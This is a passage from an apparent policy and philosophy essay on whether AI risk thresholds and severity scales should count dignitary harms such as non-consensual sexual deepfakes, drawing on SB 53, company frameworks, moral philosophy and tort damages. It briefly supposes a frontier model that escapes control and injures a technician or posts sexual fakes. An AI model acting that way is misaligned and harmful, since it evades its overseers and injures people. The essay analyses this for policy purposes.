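California's threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, or more than $1 billion in property loss. Case B involves none of these harms, so the totals stay at zero however many victims there are, including the million in Case C. The Delphi rubric did at least move Case C up to level 3 or 4.

Small changes to the case do make a difference. Suppose each victim pays $100 to a service that gets the images taken down. Slightly more than 10 million victims would then pass $1 billion. Or suppose that one victim in 10,000 suffers a serious injury, perhaps in a suicide attempt. Slightly more than 500,000 victims would be enough. In both versions the invoices or the hospital records count towards the line, and the images themselves don't. (These sums ignore the single-incident rule and the list of conduct, which would probably exclude both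 versions anyway.)

SB 53 might cover these fakes as damage to property, which it defines as "tangible or intangible". Someone could argue that a woman's control over the use of her likeness is intangible property. If each fake did more than $1,000 of damage to it, a million victims would pass the $1 billion threshold. This would be a strange way to protect dignity, because a famous actress's likeness would be worth far more than a nurse's.

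Lowering the death and damage thresholds wouldn't make SB 53 cover dignitary harms without material consequences. The law already requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. A developer would have 15 days to report a model that escaped control and broke a technician's wrist with a robot arm, but that clause wouldn't apply if the model instead posted sexual fakes of a million people. Lawmakers would have to add a kind of harm, and SB 53 doesn't schedule any regular review of the harms it covers. The annual review that a state department must conduct from January 2027 covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

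The thresholds also imply trade-off rates between casualties and money, though this seems unintended. California's threshold equates 50 people with $1 billion, or $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars imply very roughly $100 million per person. Both figures are far above the $1 million or less per death in the Delphi rubric, so the thresholds don't undervalue lives relative to money, but they assign no value to violated consent.

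*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, found that all current US state bills on frontier models define catastrophic risk by high casualty or dollar figures, while the EU also includes rights violations, disrupted infrastructure and environmental harm. For instance, the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

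### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with the state laws. By December, Congress had three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer: a revised bill from Trahan called the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. A state that added dignitary harms to its own definition could therefore probably keep them.

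The SAFE AI Act has the feature most likely to matter for dignitary harm, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as a woman whose picture a model sexualises. Liability would depend largely on whose intention counts. In Case B, the man got the picture he asked for, but the developer presumably didn't intend its model to make it.

### The case for high thresholds

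One argument for high thresholds is that people can learn from harms that happen often. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) excludes harm that happens regularly from what it calls "severe". This makes sense as a way of sorting problems, though it sounds callous. When a harm happens every day, victims complain, journalists investigate, courts hear cases, and developers can improve a filter that failed last week. Nobody can learn about engineered pandemics that way, because the first one might kill millions, so somebody has to prepare in advance. A team that watches for 40 dangers will also watch each one less closely than a team that watches for three. OpenAI similarly justifies its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safety work covers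 many lesser harms.

The remedies also differ. A filter can block a request for a nude picture of a colleague, and if it fails, the developer can fix it while the model stays on the market. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon may have to stay unreleased, and its developer has to guard it against theft. It is reasonable to write separate rules for these two problems. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophic risk. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because persuasion didn't meet the definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

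Another argument is that laws like SB 53 would work poorly against deepfakes because they cover only the largest models, whereas many of the apps that undress photographs probably run on small image models that anyone can download. Adding intimate images to SB 53 would put new duties on a few big companies and miss most of those apps. Grok, a frontier developer's chatbot, is an important exception.

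I find the argument about attention convincing for a team that evaluates models for weapons risk. The appeal to irreversibility is weaker, because many dignitary harms are irreversible as well. Nobody can make 200 colleagues unsee a picture. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, and sexualised deepfakes do fairly well on them:

- **Plausible:** they already happen.
- **Measurable:** testers can count how often a model produces one on request.
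- **Net new:** this is arguable. People could fake nudes in 2021, but the criterion also takes account of scale and cost, and both have changed a lot.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the violation is immediate, and copies are hard to recall.
- **Severe:** they fail, because the definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

The triage argument justifies a short list of risks, but it doesn't show that severity should be measured only by deaths and financial losses. If harms that occur regularly can't count as severe, a harm loses the label by becoming common, even though each new victim suffers as much as the first. Specialists may know that "severe" has a technical meaning in these documents, but a minister or journalist who reads that deepfakes are not a "severe" harm probably won't.

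### Which duties are binding, published and audited

The defence works only if the other rules do their job. On paper they are much weaker than the rules for catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with civil penalties for violations. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. A usage policy, by contrast, mainly binds the customer, and the company writes it, enforces it and can change it. Anthropic revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) summarises the latest version, which took effect on November 12.

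Company frameworks aren't binding by themselves, and the law makes them binding only for catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it can't commit to following the policy's industry-wide recommendations on its own.

SB 53 requires developers to publish any general restrictions on a new frontier model's use before releasing it, including any general ban on sexual images of real people. But the law's prohibition on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety framework. A developer that published such a ban and then ignored it wouldn't break that prohibition, though it might break consumer protection law.

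Companies publish information about everyday harms. OpenAI released a community safety report in October 2026, and Anthropic describes misuse in its threat intelligence reports, though SB 53 doesn't require these reports.

The gap is narrower for audits, because outside checks on catastrophic risk are new and patchy. SB 53 and the RAISE Act only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS notes that a requirement to hire them was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped from the final text. Illinois has since approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory. Anthropic's new risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let four outside organisations examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, according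 to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Crossing a threshold can also lead a company to spend a great deal of money. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to their computing costs. Nothing in these frameworks would require a company to spend that much on preventing intimate image abuse, though it could choose to.

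Governments can write binding rules about intimate images, as the EU did when it banned nudification systems, so the weakness is in relying on company policies alone.

### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 governments, uses no death or damage threshold. Its chapter on malicious use covers non-consensual intimate imagery alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that deepfake pornography disproportionately targets women and girls. This shows that experts on catastrophic risk can cover such imagery and catastrophic risks in one document. Doing so is easier for them than for a legislature, because a review of evidence can add a topic without giving anyone a new duty. The report also groups intimate images with scams, fraud and blackmail, much as the Delphi study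 did.

The report says that these harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. This complicates the defence of thresholds, because the argument for leaving regular harms to ordinary rules assumes that people can see those harms and learn from them. That is hard without good data, and in Case A, where the woman never finds out, there may be no visible harm to learn from.

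## Philosophical arguments about harm without loss

California's law and OpenAI's framework both leave out Case A, in which a man makes a fake of a woman he knows and shows it to nobody. A sceptic could say that severity scales should leave it out too, because they rank harms and nothing in the woman's life has gone worse. She works, sees her friends and sleeps exactly as she would have if he had never made the fake.

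Philosophers were arguing about this long before deepfakes, mostly through cases of trespass and rape.

### Harm as a setback to interests

The sceptic's position draws on an account of harm that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set out in *Harm to Others* (1984). On this account, an act harms someone if it sets back one of their interests, which are the things they have a stake in, such as health, money and a good name. For the question of what the criminal law may forbid, Feinberg counted only setbacks that also wrong the person, so a shop that fairly wins customers from its rival does no harm in his sense.

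AI harm lists often define harm in a similar way. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) defines it as "any adverse effect or damage" and divides it into more than 66 types, intended for scoring. The secret fake has no obvious effect on the woman, so the definition seems to exclude it. But the list includes "personality theft" and the loss of individual control and choice, which fit Case A fairly well. Anyone using the taxonomy would have to decide whether to follow the definition or the list.

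Feinberg rejected the sceptic's assumption that an unnoticed act can't set back an interest. He thought that a man is harmed when people in a distant place believe a lie about him, even if he never hears of it, because he has an interest in his reputation. Likewise, the woman could have an interest in nobody making sexual images of her, and the man who made one would set that interest back as soon as he made it.

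This reply risks making "harm" mean the same as "wrong", because we could always name an interest to match a wrong. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, avoids this by using the philosopher David Owens's distinction between interests that matter apart from anyone's rights and interests in having a say. Being liked is an interest of the first kind, since it is good for you even though people who dislike you do you no wrong. Deciding who may enter your house is an interest of the second kind. Kirkpatrick uses "harm" only for setbacks to the first kind of interest and calls an act that violates only someone's say a "bare wronging".

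In 2006, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein gave a well-known example of a wrong that causes no loss. While you are at work, a stranger opens your front door without damaging the lock, naps in your bed on his own sheets and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out and lose nothing, but he has still wronged you, because he used your home for his purposes without your permission. The law of battery similarly covers offensive contact that leaves no mark.

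One objection to Ripstein's conclusion is that the rule against trespass protects people from theft and fear, and would protect them badly if it made an exception for people who nap in someone else's house and leave it as they found it. On this view, the nap is wrong only because it breaks a rule that prevents harm. This explanation is plausible for trespass but much harder to believe for rape.

### The pure case

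Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, define harm as a change for the worse in somebody's prospects, and then describe a rape that makes nobody's prospects worse. The victim is unconscious from drink or drugs and never learns what happened. The rapist wears a condom, causes no injury and tells no one. A bus kills him as he leaves the house, and it would have killed him anyway. The rape harms nobody by this definition, yet it is clearly wrong, so its wrongness can't consist in harm. Gardner and Shute call this the pure case because it leaves out everything that usually accompanies a rape.

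Gardner and Shute have another argument that doesn't depend on the contrived story about the bus. Apart from physical injury, they say, what a rape victim suffers afterwards depends on how she judges what the man did to her. She may feel humiliated or stop trusting men, but these reactions are reasonable only if he did something to warrant them. If the rape were wrong only because she reacted this way, she would have had no reason to do so, and her suffering would be unreasonable. Since it plainly isn't, the rape must already have been wrong before she reacted.

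This matters for Case B, in which 200 colleagues see the fake and the woman is distressed. A scale with a column for psychological harm scores her distress. If Gardner and Shute are right, her distress is a response to an injury that the scale doesn't score.

*Rethinking the Wrong of Rape* (2021) argues that trauma is largely the nervous system's automatic response to a threat, so it can occur before the victim makes any judgement. On this view, Gardner and Shute's pure case isn't a harmless rape, and the wrong of rape lies in its central harm after all. That may be right about rape, but it doesn't apply to Case A, because the man never goes near the woman and her nervous system can't respond to files on his laptop. Case A is therefore a cleaner example of a wrong without harm than Gardner and Shute's.

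One could also count the violation itself as a harm. Gardner and Shute find this obscure and uncomfortably close to the old idea that rape leaves a woman spoiled. They also ask what anyone would gain by calling the violation a harm. Philosophers may gain little, but the label matters a lot to someone building a severity scale, because a wrong that isn't counted as a harm gets no score.

A scale could still cover Case A indirectly. Gardner and Shute think that the law may punish even the pure case, because a law that tolerated harmless rapes would lead to more rapes and more fear. *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape* questions how a rape that nobody detects could affect the number of rapes. Spena, in *Harmless Rapes?*, calls the puzzle a false problem for the principle that law should only prevent harm. Following Gardner and Shute's reasoning, a risk assessor could treat Case A as a chance of Case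 B. Private files do get out, as when a friend found the law student's images in Hong Kong. This is a sensible way to score real cases, but it makes the severity of the act depend on how well the man secures his files.

A rater also can't tell from the pure case of rape which severity level to choose. Gardner and Shute point out that it is also wrong to shake someone's hand without consent, or to strip her wallpaper while she is out at work. Consent is missing in all these cases, so its absence can't explain why rape is so much worse. They argue that rape is worse because the rapist treats a person as a thing to use. Anyone who wants to place a deepfake between the handshake and the rape needs a similar account of what makes one wrong worse than another.

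### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman imagined a sealed version of Case A. The technology guarantees that the woman can never find out about the deepfake and that the man can't show it to anyone. Three claims then all look true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is normally acceptable.
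3. Under these conditions, there is no morally relevant difference between the deepfake and the fantasy.

These claims can't all be true, and Öhman called the problem the pervert's dilemma. He resolved it by giving up the claim that a single sealed deepfake, considered on its own, is wrong. He argued that deepfake pornography is wrong as a practice because it helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even though no single video makes the difference. Fantasies aren't part of such a practice, since men and women both have them all the time. On this view, a rater should give Case A the lowest level but can still rate the practice as severe.

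Kirkpatrick objects that this misidentifies the source of the wrong. He suspects that most people would still say the maker of a deepfake had wronged the person in it if that person were a rich, white, heterosexual man, and the oppression of women can't explain why. But this is an appeal to intuition, and intuitions about private deepfakes differ. Öhman conceded that he had no data on what most people think. Kirkpatrick admits to "a genuine intuition stalemate" and notes much broader agreement about the pure case of rape. He also quotes two philosophers, Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, who don't find it obvious that someone who keeps a deepfake to himself does anything inherently wrong.

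The other way out of the dilemma is to find a relevant difference between a deepfake and a fantasy. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, argues that sexual images need separate consent. If a hidden camera films a couple having sex in a rented flat, they consented to the sex but not to the recording. They have a claim over the recording because it is *of* them. People might recognise them in it, and even a blurred frame derives from their bodies. Photographers have always edited their pictures, and editing doesn't break either connection. So when someone adds sexual content to an ordinary photograph of a woman, it becomes pornography of her and needs her consent. A fantasy is different because it is not an image of anyone in this sense.

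A critic could reply that a couple's consent to filming matters because the camera exposes something that really happened, whereas a deepfake exposes nothing. Benn answers that privacy itself rests on consent, since people who let others into their lives have less privacy but suffer no violation. This shows that consent matters when there is something private to expose, but her comparison with photographs doesn't quite settle whether it also matters when there isn't, which is where she and the critic disagree.

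Benn's argument also makes it hard to count victims. She thinks that using one pixel of your skin colour in a sexual image probably wouldn't require your consent, and she leaves the exact line to future research. She notes that if the connection between people and the images derived from their pictures never breaks, everyone whose pictures trained an image generator could object whenever someone uses it to make pornography. One man's private picture could then count as a catastrophe on a scale that rises with the number of victims.

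Kirkpatrick compares the deepfake to a forged cheque. You owe a man £50, and he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself exactly £50. You are no worse off than if you had paid him, but he made a decision that was yours to make. The maker of a deepfake likewise has a woman perform acts she didn't choose. Kirkpatrick accepts painting a celebrity from a photograph or drawing a rude cartoon of a politician, because artists interpret their subjects through their own skill, whereas deepfake software processes a person's biometric data to produce a performance.

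That distinction oddly implies that a skilled painter's lifelike nude of a colleague would wrong her less than the clumsy output of an app, and that a computer-generated picture of her in a wizard's hat would be the same kind of wrong as a computer-generated nude. Kirkpatrick could say that the nude is worse for other reasons, and he does accept that the oppression of women explains how severe many of these wrongs are. But then a rater can conclude from the violation of authority only that Case A is wrong, and has to determine its severity level on other grounds.

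*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) offers a reason why the nude is worse. Users of the early deepfake forums casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. Since they wanted a specific woman, power over her was probably part of the attraction, and Rini and Cohen call the result "virtual domination". This account covers Case A, though a sceptic will point out that domination usually limits what people can do, and the woman in Case A can do everything she could do before.

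Their idea of illocutionary harm fits Case B better. They tell a legend in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows that nobody will believe it and only wants to make the man deny it. A woman who has to tell 200 colleagues that a picture is fake suffers a similar harm, even if they all believe her. Bariach and colleagues extend the point to people who have to plead with platforms to take images down. None of the ten columns in the Delphi rubric obviously covers this kind of harm.

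Bariach and colleagues also hold that the sexual harm can begin when someone makes the image. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise says that the central harm lies in making and circulating sexual images without consent, not mainly in deceiving viewers. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) go further and argue that making such images breaches women's rights, including their freedom of expression, because the threat of deepfakes drives women offline. This last argument applies even if nobody shares a particular image. But women withdraw because they know that men make these pictures, and one more secret picture doesn't change what they know. The argument is therefore a good reason not to allow the practice, but it gives only weak support for any particular score in Case A.

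### Representational harm

Degrading images don't always have an individual victim. Wolfe and colleagues, cited by Bariach and colleagues, found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was 42% likely to produce a sexualised picture of a woman, against 9% for a man. Many of the women in these pictures don't exist. If the pictures do harm, it is by demeaning women as a group.

Researchers disagree about whether they must show that a demeaning depiction affects viewers before calling it a harm. Jennifer Chien and David Danks argued in 2024 for measuring changes in people's thoughts and feelings as well as their behaviour. This approach gives a severity scale something to record and explains why a demeaning picture that millions see is worse than one that nobody sees.

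It also has two drawbacks. First, evidence may never arrive. Benn notes that researchers have found it notoriously difficult to establish that pornography causes harm, so a rater who waited for proof could keep the score at level 1 for decades. Second, the score depends perversely on the audience. In a society so prejudiced that one more insulting picture changes nobody's mind, the picture would do no measurable harm.

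Another approach is to ask how an image affects people's standing. The philosopher Rae Langton argued in 1993 that some speech is itself an act of subordination. When a legislator under apartheid declared that Black people could not vote, the declaration lowered their rank whatever anyone thought of it. Kirkpatrick applies Langton's argument to private deepfakes, but it is weaker there because a man with an app lacks the legislator's authority. Raters could take authority into account. A passport office whose software labels a Black woman's photograph as an ape has some official power over her, so the label comes closer to Langton's example than the same label in a photo-sorting app. Raters would not need to survey viewers in either case.

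### Ranking and adding up

If these wrongs belong on a severity scale, someone still has to rank them against deaths and financial losses. Khan and Prithula coded how directly 11 ethical theories condemn each type of harm. On a scale where 3 means that every theory condemns it directly, reputational and identity harms averaged 2.09, financial and job losses 1.91, and physical harm 2.91. This is mild evidence against automatically ranking identity harms below financial ones. The scores don't measure severity, though, because every theory might directly condemn a minor wrong such as stealing a pencil.

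The harder question is whether many small wrongs add up to a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon says the station should free him no matter how many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. He does allow numbers to count when the smaller harms are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one, as paralysis might be to death.

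Alastair Norcross argues that enough headaches could outweigh a death. He says people already accept trades like this. For example, a lower speed limit would save lives, but most of us would rather travel faster.

Larry Temkin's argument raises a problem for severity scales. Two years of torture seem less bad than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem less bad than eight years of something milder still. If we keep going, we reach an immensely long life with one extra mosquito bite a month. Each step seems right, but almost nobody thinks the bites are worse than the torture. Either some step is wrong, or A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. If Temkin is right about the second possibility, no scale from 1 to 5 can capture all our judgements, because a number greater than B's is always greater than any number below B's.

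A similar chain could run from one death, through a larger number of rapes, to an enormous number of secret deepfakes. A rater who accepts every step has to rank the deepfakes above the death. A cap blocks the chain, so it isn't automatically a mistake. Scanlon's view gives a good reason why missed football matches should never outweigh a death. Applying the same cap to Case B requires an argument that a sexual violation is more like a missed match than like paralysis. That argument will be hard to make to survivors, many of whom describe what happened to them as sexual abuse.

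The privacy column of the Delphi rubric has a different kind of cap, which keeps the score low when there is only one victim, however badly that person is harmed. Scanlon's method doesn't support this cap, since it compares people one at a time and counts each person's complaint in full. Norcross's method doesn't either, because it adds up what each victim suffers.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think that certain values can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a rater can't decide whether Case B is worse than a broken leg. If the two were exactly equal, making the fracture slightly worse should make it the worse of the two. If she still can't decide, they may be neither equal nor rankable, or she may not know how they compare.

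Putting dignitary harms in a separate column lets assessors rate them against each other without comparing them to deaths. This is honest, but whoever controls a single safety budget still has to divide it, and will make that comparison without guidance.

A severity floor stops a harm from scoring below a given level, for instance by rating every sexual deepfake made without consent at 2 or higher, even if there is only one victim. In the Delphi rubric, this would rate Case A as equal to a severe injury. A floor of 3 would rate it as equal to a death, which few people would accept. A floor therefore sets a trade-off rate between harms, and its designers should check which other harms get the same score.

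Outright prohibitions, such as the EU's ban on nudification systems, apply regardless of how severe the harm is rated. Germany's constitutional court took a related position when it refused to let the state weigh some lives against others. A ban makes clear what companies may not do, and it works well where little is lost by forbidding something entirely. But regulators still have to consider severity when they set priorities, such as whether to investigate a nudification app before a faulty medical device.

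### Is dignity too vague to score?

Even people who agree with all this may doubt that raters can score dignity consistently. In a 2003 editorial, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept, arguing that it meant nothing beyond respect for persons or their autonomy. In a 2008 article, the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden compared how courts use the word. He found that they share a minimal core, roughly that every human being has a worth that others must respect, but disagree widely about what follows from it.

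In the 1990s, French authorities banned shows in which customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, for entertainment, because they said the shows violated human dignity. Wackenheim, who had agreed to the work and wore protective padding, said the ban violated his own dignity. Two raters would give the same event opposite scores if one sided with the authorities and the other with Wackenheim.

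Macklin's objection does less damage to the idea of dignitary harm than it seems to, because it includes a replacement. If dignity is only respect for autonomy, a scale can drop the word and ask whether the person consented. That question has a fairly clear answer in Cases A, B and C, and neither Benn nor Kirkpatrick relies on the concept of dignity in their arguments. de Ruiter (2021), who does not think that deepfakes are inherently wrong, also asks whether the person would object to how the deepfake represents them, and raters can often answer that without speaking to the victim. Consent can't cover a group that nobody could ask for permission, or a dead woman whose voice someone has put into a chatbot. Macklin traced concern about the treatment of dead bodies to the feelings of relatives and respect for the wishes of the living, so a rater who followed Macklin could score the chatbot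 by what it does to the woman's family.

In reply, Jeremy Waldron keeps the word "dignity" and defines it more precisely. He argues that dignity was once the high rank of nobles and that modern societies have given that rank to everyone. An attack on dignity treats someone as having a lower rank than other people. Waldron separates this from hurt feelings, so a rater wouldn't have to judge how upset the victim was. She would ask whether the act treated the victim as having less standing than others, as a degrading label does but a rude restaurant review doesn't.

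This account fits Case B well, because the fake lowers the woman's standing in front of 200 people who work with her. Case A is harder. Nobody could touch a duke without his permission, and the man in Case A acted as if he didn't need the woman's. But rank depends mostly on how other people treat someone, and nobody else treats her any differently. A rater who followed Waldron would therefore have firm grounds for scoring Case B but weaker grounds for scoring Case A.

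## What tort law requires and awards

Tort law lets one person sue another for a wrong such as trespass, libel or careless driving. Judges and juries have weighed wrongs like those in Cases A and B for centuries. Because they award money for both humiliation and broken legs, their awards are a good place to look for trade-off rates between such harms.

### Torts that need no injury

In 1703 the English judge Sir John Holt heard the case of Matthew Ashby, a voter whom a constable had turned away from the poll. Ashby's candidates won anyway, so he suffered no material loss. Holt thought Ashby could still sue, just as a man can sue over a cuff on the ear that costs him nothing to treat. The other judges outvoted Holt, but the House of Lords agreed with him.

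American law still treats deliberate contact that would offend a reasonable sense of dignity as battery, even if it leaves no bruise and even if the victim is unaware of it at the time. Kissing a sleeping stranger is battery, for example. In *Fisher*, the case of the plate snatched from a Black patron's hand, the jury awarded the patron $400 for his humiliation and $500 to punish the hotel, a total of about $9,000 in today's money.

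False imprisonment, the unlawful confinement of a person, needs no injury either. American courts generally require that the prisoner noticed the confinement or was harmed by it, but English courts don't. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), the House of Lords said that unlawful confinement is false imprisonment even if the prisoner never notices it, although such a prisoner should normally receive only token damages. Civil assault means making someone expect immediate unwanted contact, so a person who notices nothing cannot be a victim of it.

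Defamation is a false statement that damages a person's reputation and reaches at least one other person. American courts traditionally presume harm from written falsehoods and from a few kinds of spoken ones, such as an accusation of serious crime. English courts used to do much the same, but since 2013 claimants there have had to show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

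Case A fits none of these torts, because the man doesn't touch, threaten or confine the woman, and he tells nobody anything. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing over fake bikini pictures of herself, compared them to a stranger stripping her in the street, according to AP's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). Unlike the man in Case A, that stranger would commit battery. Battery also covers contact with things closely connected with the body, like the plate in Fisher's hand. Benn's argument that a deepfake is *of* the woman could support extending battery to pictures, though that would be a large extension.

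### A severity filter for distress

Case B involves distress, which has its own American tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claimant has to prove that the defendant acted outrageously, that he meant to cause distress or recklessly ignored the risk, and that the distress was severe. Courts apply these requirements strictly because people often upset each other on purpose.

The woman in Case B would probably pass the first test. She might fail the last one, because she has no diagnosis and still goes to work, and a judge could decide that her distress is ordinary. A woman who copes well may therefore lose where a more fragile woman would win. Vulnerability modifiers on severity scales raise the same difficulty.

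The best-known case about a sexually humiliating depiction that nobody believed is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the parody as fact, but awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the award on free speech grounds, because Falwell was a public figure and the magazine had made no false claim of fact. The jury evidently considered the humiliation a serious harm, and the Court didn't dispute that, so the final award of zero doesn't reflect how severe the harm was.

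### One tort or several

Casebooks use "dignitary torts" as a catchall for offensive battery, defamation, false imprisonment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and four privacy torts, as Keating's review in Jotwell explains. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, two historians of American tort law, think these torts protect different interests. They also think the common law made it hard to work out a general account of dignity, because it develops one type of claim at a time. A severity scale with a single column for dignity assumes that these wrongs have something in common, which Abraham and White doubt.

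Sugarman and Boucher (2019), in *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts*, argue that the dignitary torts are all at their core about affronts to the victim's dignity, and that their differences arose because each tort developed separately. They would apply one standard to all of them, which they expect would make claims over verbal sexual harassment much easier and rule out claims for trivial touching that now technically counts as battery.

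This disagreement affects how to read the awards. If Sugarman and Boucher are right, the law sets a harder test for the woman in Case B than for a patron who loses his plate only because of a historical accident, and the difference is no evidence of which wrong is worse. If Abraham and White are right, the different tests might reflect real differences between the interests, though nobody has shown that they do.

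Tort cases also don't include every dignitary claim. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019), a reply to Abraham and White, points out that some of these claims moved into public accommodations laws, which forbid businesses such as hotels and restaurants from turning people away because of race. A patron in Fisher's position today might well sue under one of those laws, and a search for battery awards would miss his case.

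### What courts pay when there is no loss

Four kinds of damages matter here, because a claimant can get them without a receipt or a medical bill:

- **Nominal damages** are a token sum, often $1 or £1, which records that the defendant violated a right.
- **General damages** cover things like pain and humiliation, which a judge or jury has to estimate.
- **Presumed damages** are general damages that a court awards without evidence that the harm occurred, usually because it is very likely and hard to prove.
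- **Statutory damages** are a sum or range that legislators fix in advance, so that the claimant doesn't have to prove a loss at all.

In many American states, juries can add punitive damages to any of these. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company hauled a mobile home across an elderly couple's snowy field after they had repeatedly refused permission, but did no damage. The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and Wisconsin's supreme court upheld both. The case resembles Ripstein's example of a stranger who naps in your bed. The $100,000 reflects how badly the company behaved and how much it takes to deter a company, not the size of the couple's injury.

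### Proof of harm in American courts

The Supreme Court's main decision on damages for a violated right is *Carey v. Piphus* (1978). Chicago schools had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing, one for apparently smoking marijuana and the other for wearing an earring. The Court held that the pupils could recover damages for distress if they proved that the lack of a proper hearing had caused it, and that without such proof they could recover at most $1.

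The pupils' lawyers had pointed to libel, where courts presume damages. The justices replied that a libel almost certainly hurts its victim in ways that are hard to prove, whereas a pupil who deserved his suspension may not care that he had no hearing. A sexual fake that 200 colleagues have seen is much more like a libel than like a missing hearing, so the reasoning in *Carey* supports presumed damages in Case B but not in Case A, where the woman certainly isn't upset.

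Officials at a public college in Georgia stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from speaking about his faith on campus, then dropped the policy they had enforced after he sued. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), eight Supreme Court justices held that his claim for nominal damages kept the case alive, because even a dollar partly redresses a completed violation. Chief Justice John Roberts, the only dissenter, thought that judges who award a payment that compensates for nothing are only giving an opinion.

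Three months later, the Court decided *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the most important of these cases for Case A. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had been comparing only people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marking matches on their credit files. Sergio Ramirez learned that his file was marked when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false matches, and a jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages.

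The parties agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to businesses during the period in question, but not on the other 6,332. By five votes to four, the justices held that the first group had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation, and that the second group hadn't and so couldn't sue for damages in federal court over the false matches. The majority compared the second group's files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

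The picture in Case A closely resembles that letter. The majority held only that federal judges can't hear a damages claim without concrete harm, not that unsent files wrong nobody, and they accepted that intangible injuries such as reputational damage can be concrete. They also left open whether emotional harm from learning about a risk would be enough, so a woman who discovered the picture might have a case based on her shock. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that courts had traditionally heard claims over violated private rights without requiring any further injury. The five-to-four vote suggests that the point is unsettled among experienced judges.

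Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, argue that American courts systematically undercount injuries of this sort, leaving countless privacy violations without a remedy. They call the law's treatment of privacy harm a "jumbled, incoherent mess". They also argue that whether claimants must prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. If legislators allow private suits in order to enforce a rule, as they often do in privacy law, the claimant's injury is, in their view, irrelevant.

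If they are right, low awards and dismissals are weak evidence that a harm is small. A defender of the courts could answer that a company could owe billions for a coding error nobody noticed without the filter. *TransUnion* was partly such a case, since the original verdict was about $60 million, mostly for people whose files stayed inside the company.

State courts don't have to follow the federal rule. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue a theme park that had taken her teenage son's thumbprint without the written consent that state law requires, though she alleged no other injury. The law allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle claims under the same law over software that recognised faces in users' photos, and users who filed claims got a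 few hundred dollars each.

### England

English courts have reached nearly the opposite result from *TransUnion* in cases about misuse of private information. Reporters at the Mirror newspapers hacked celebrities' voicemails for years, and in *Gulati v MGN* (2015) a judge awarded eight victims between £72,500 and £260,250 each. The publisher argued that it should pay only for distress, but the judge held that it also had to compensate the victims for losing control over their private information. The Court of Appeal agreed.

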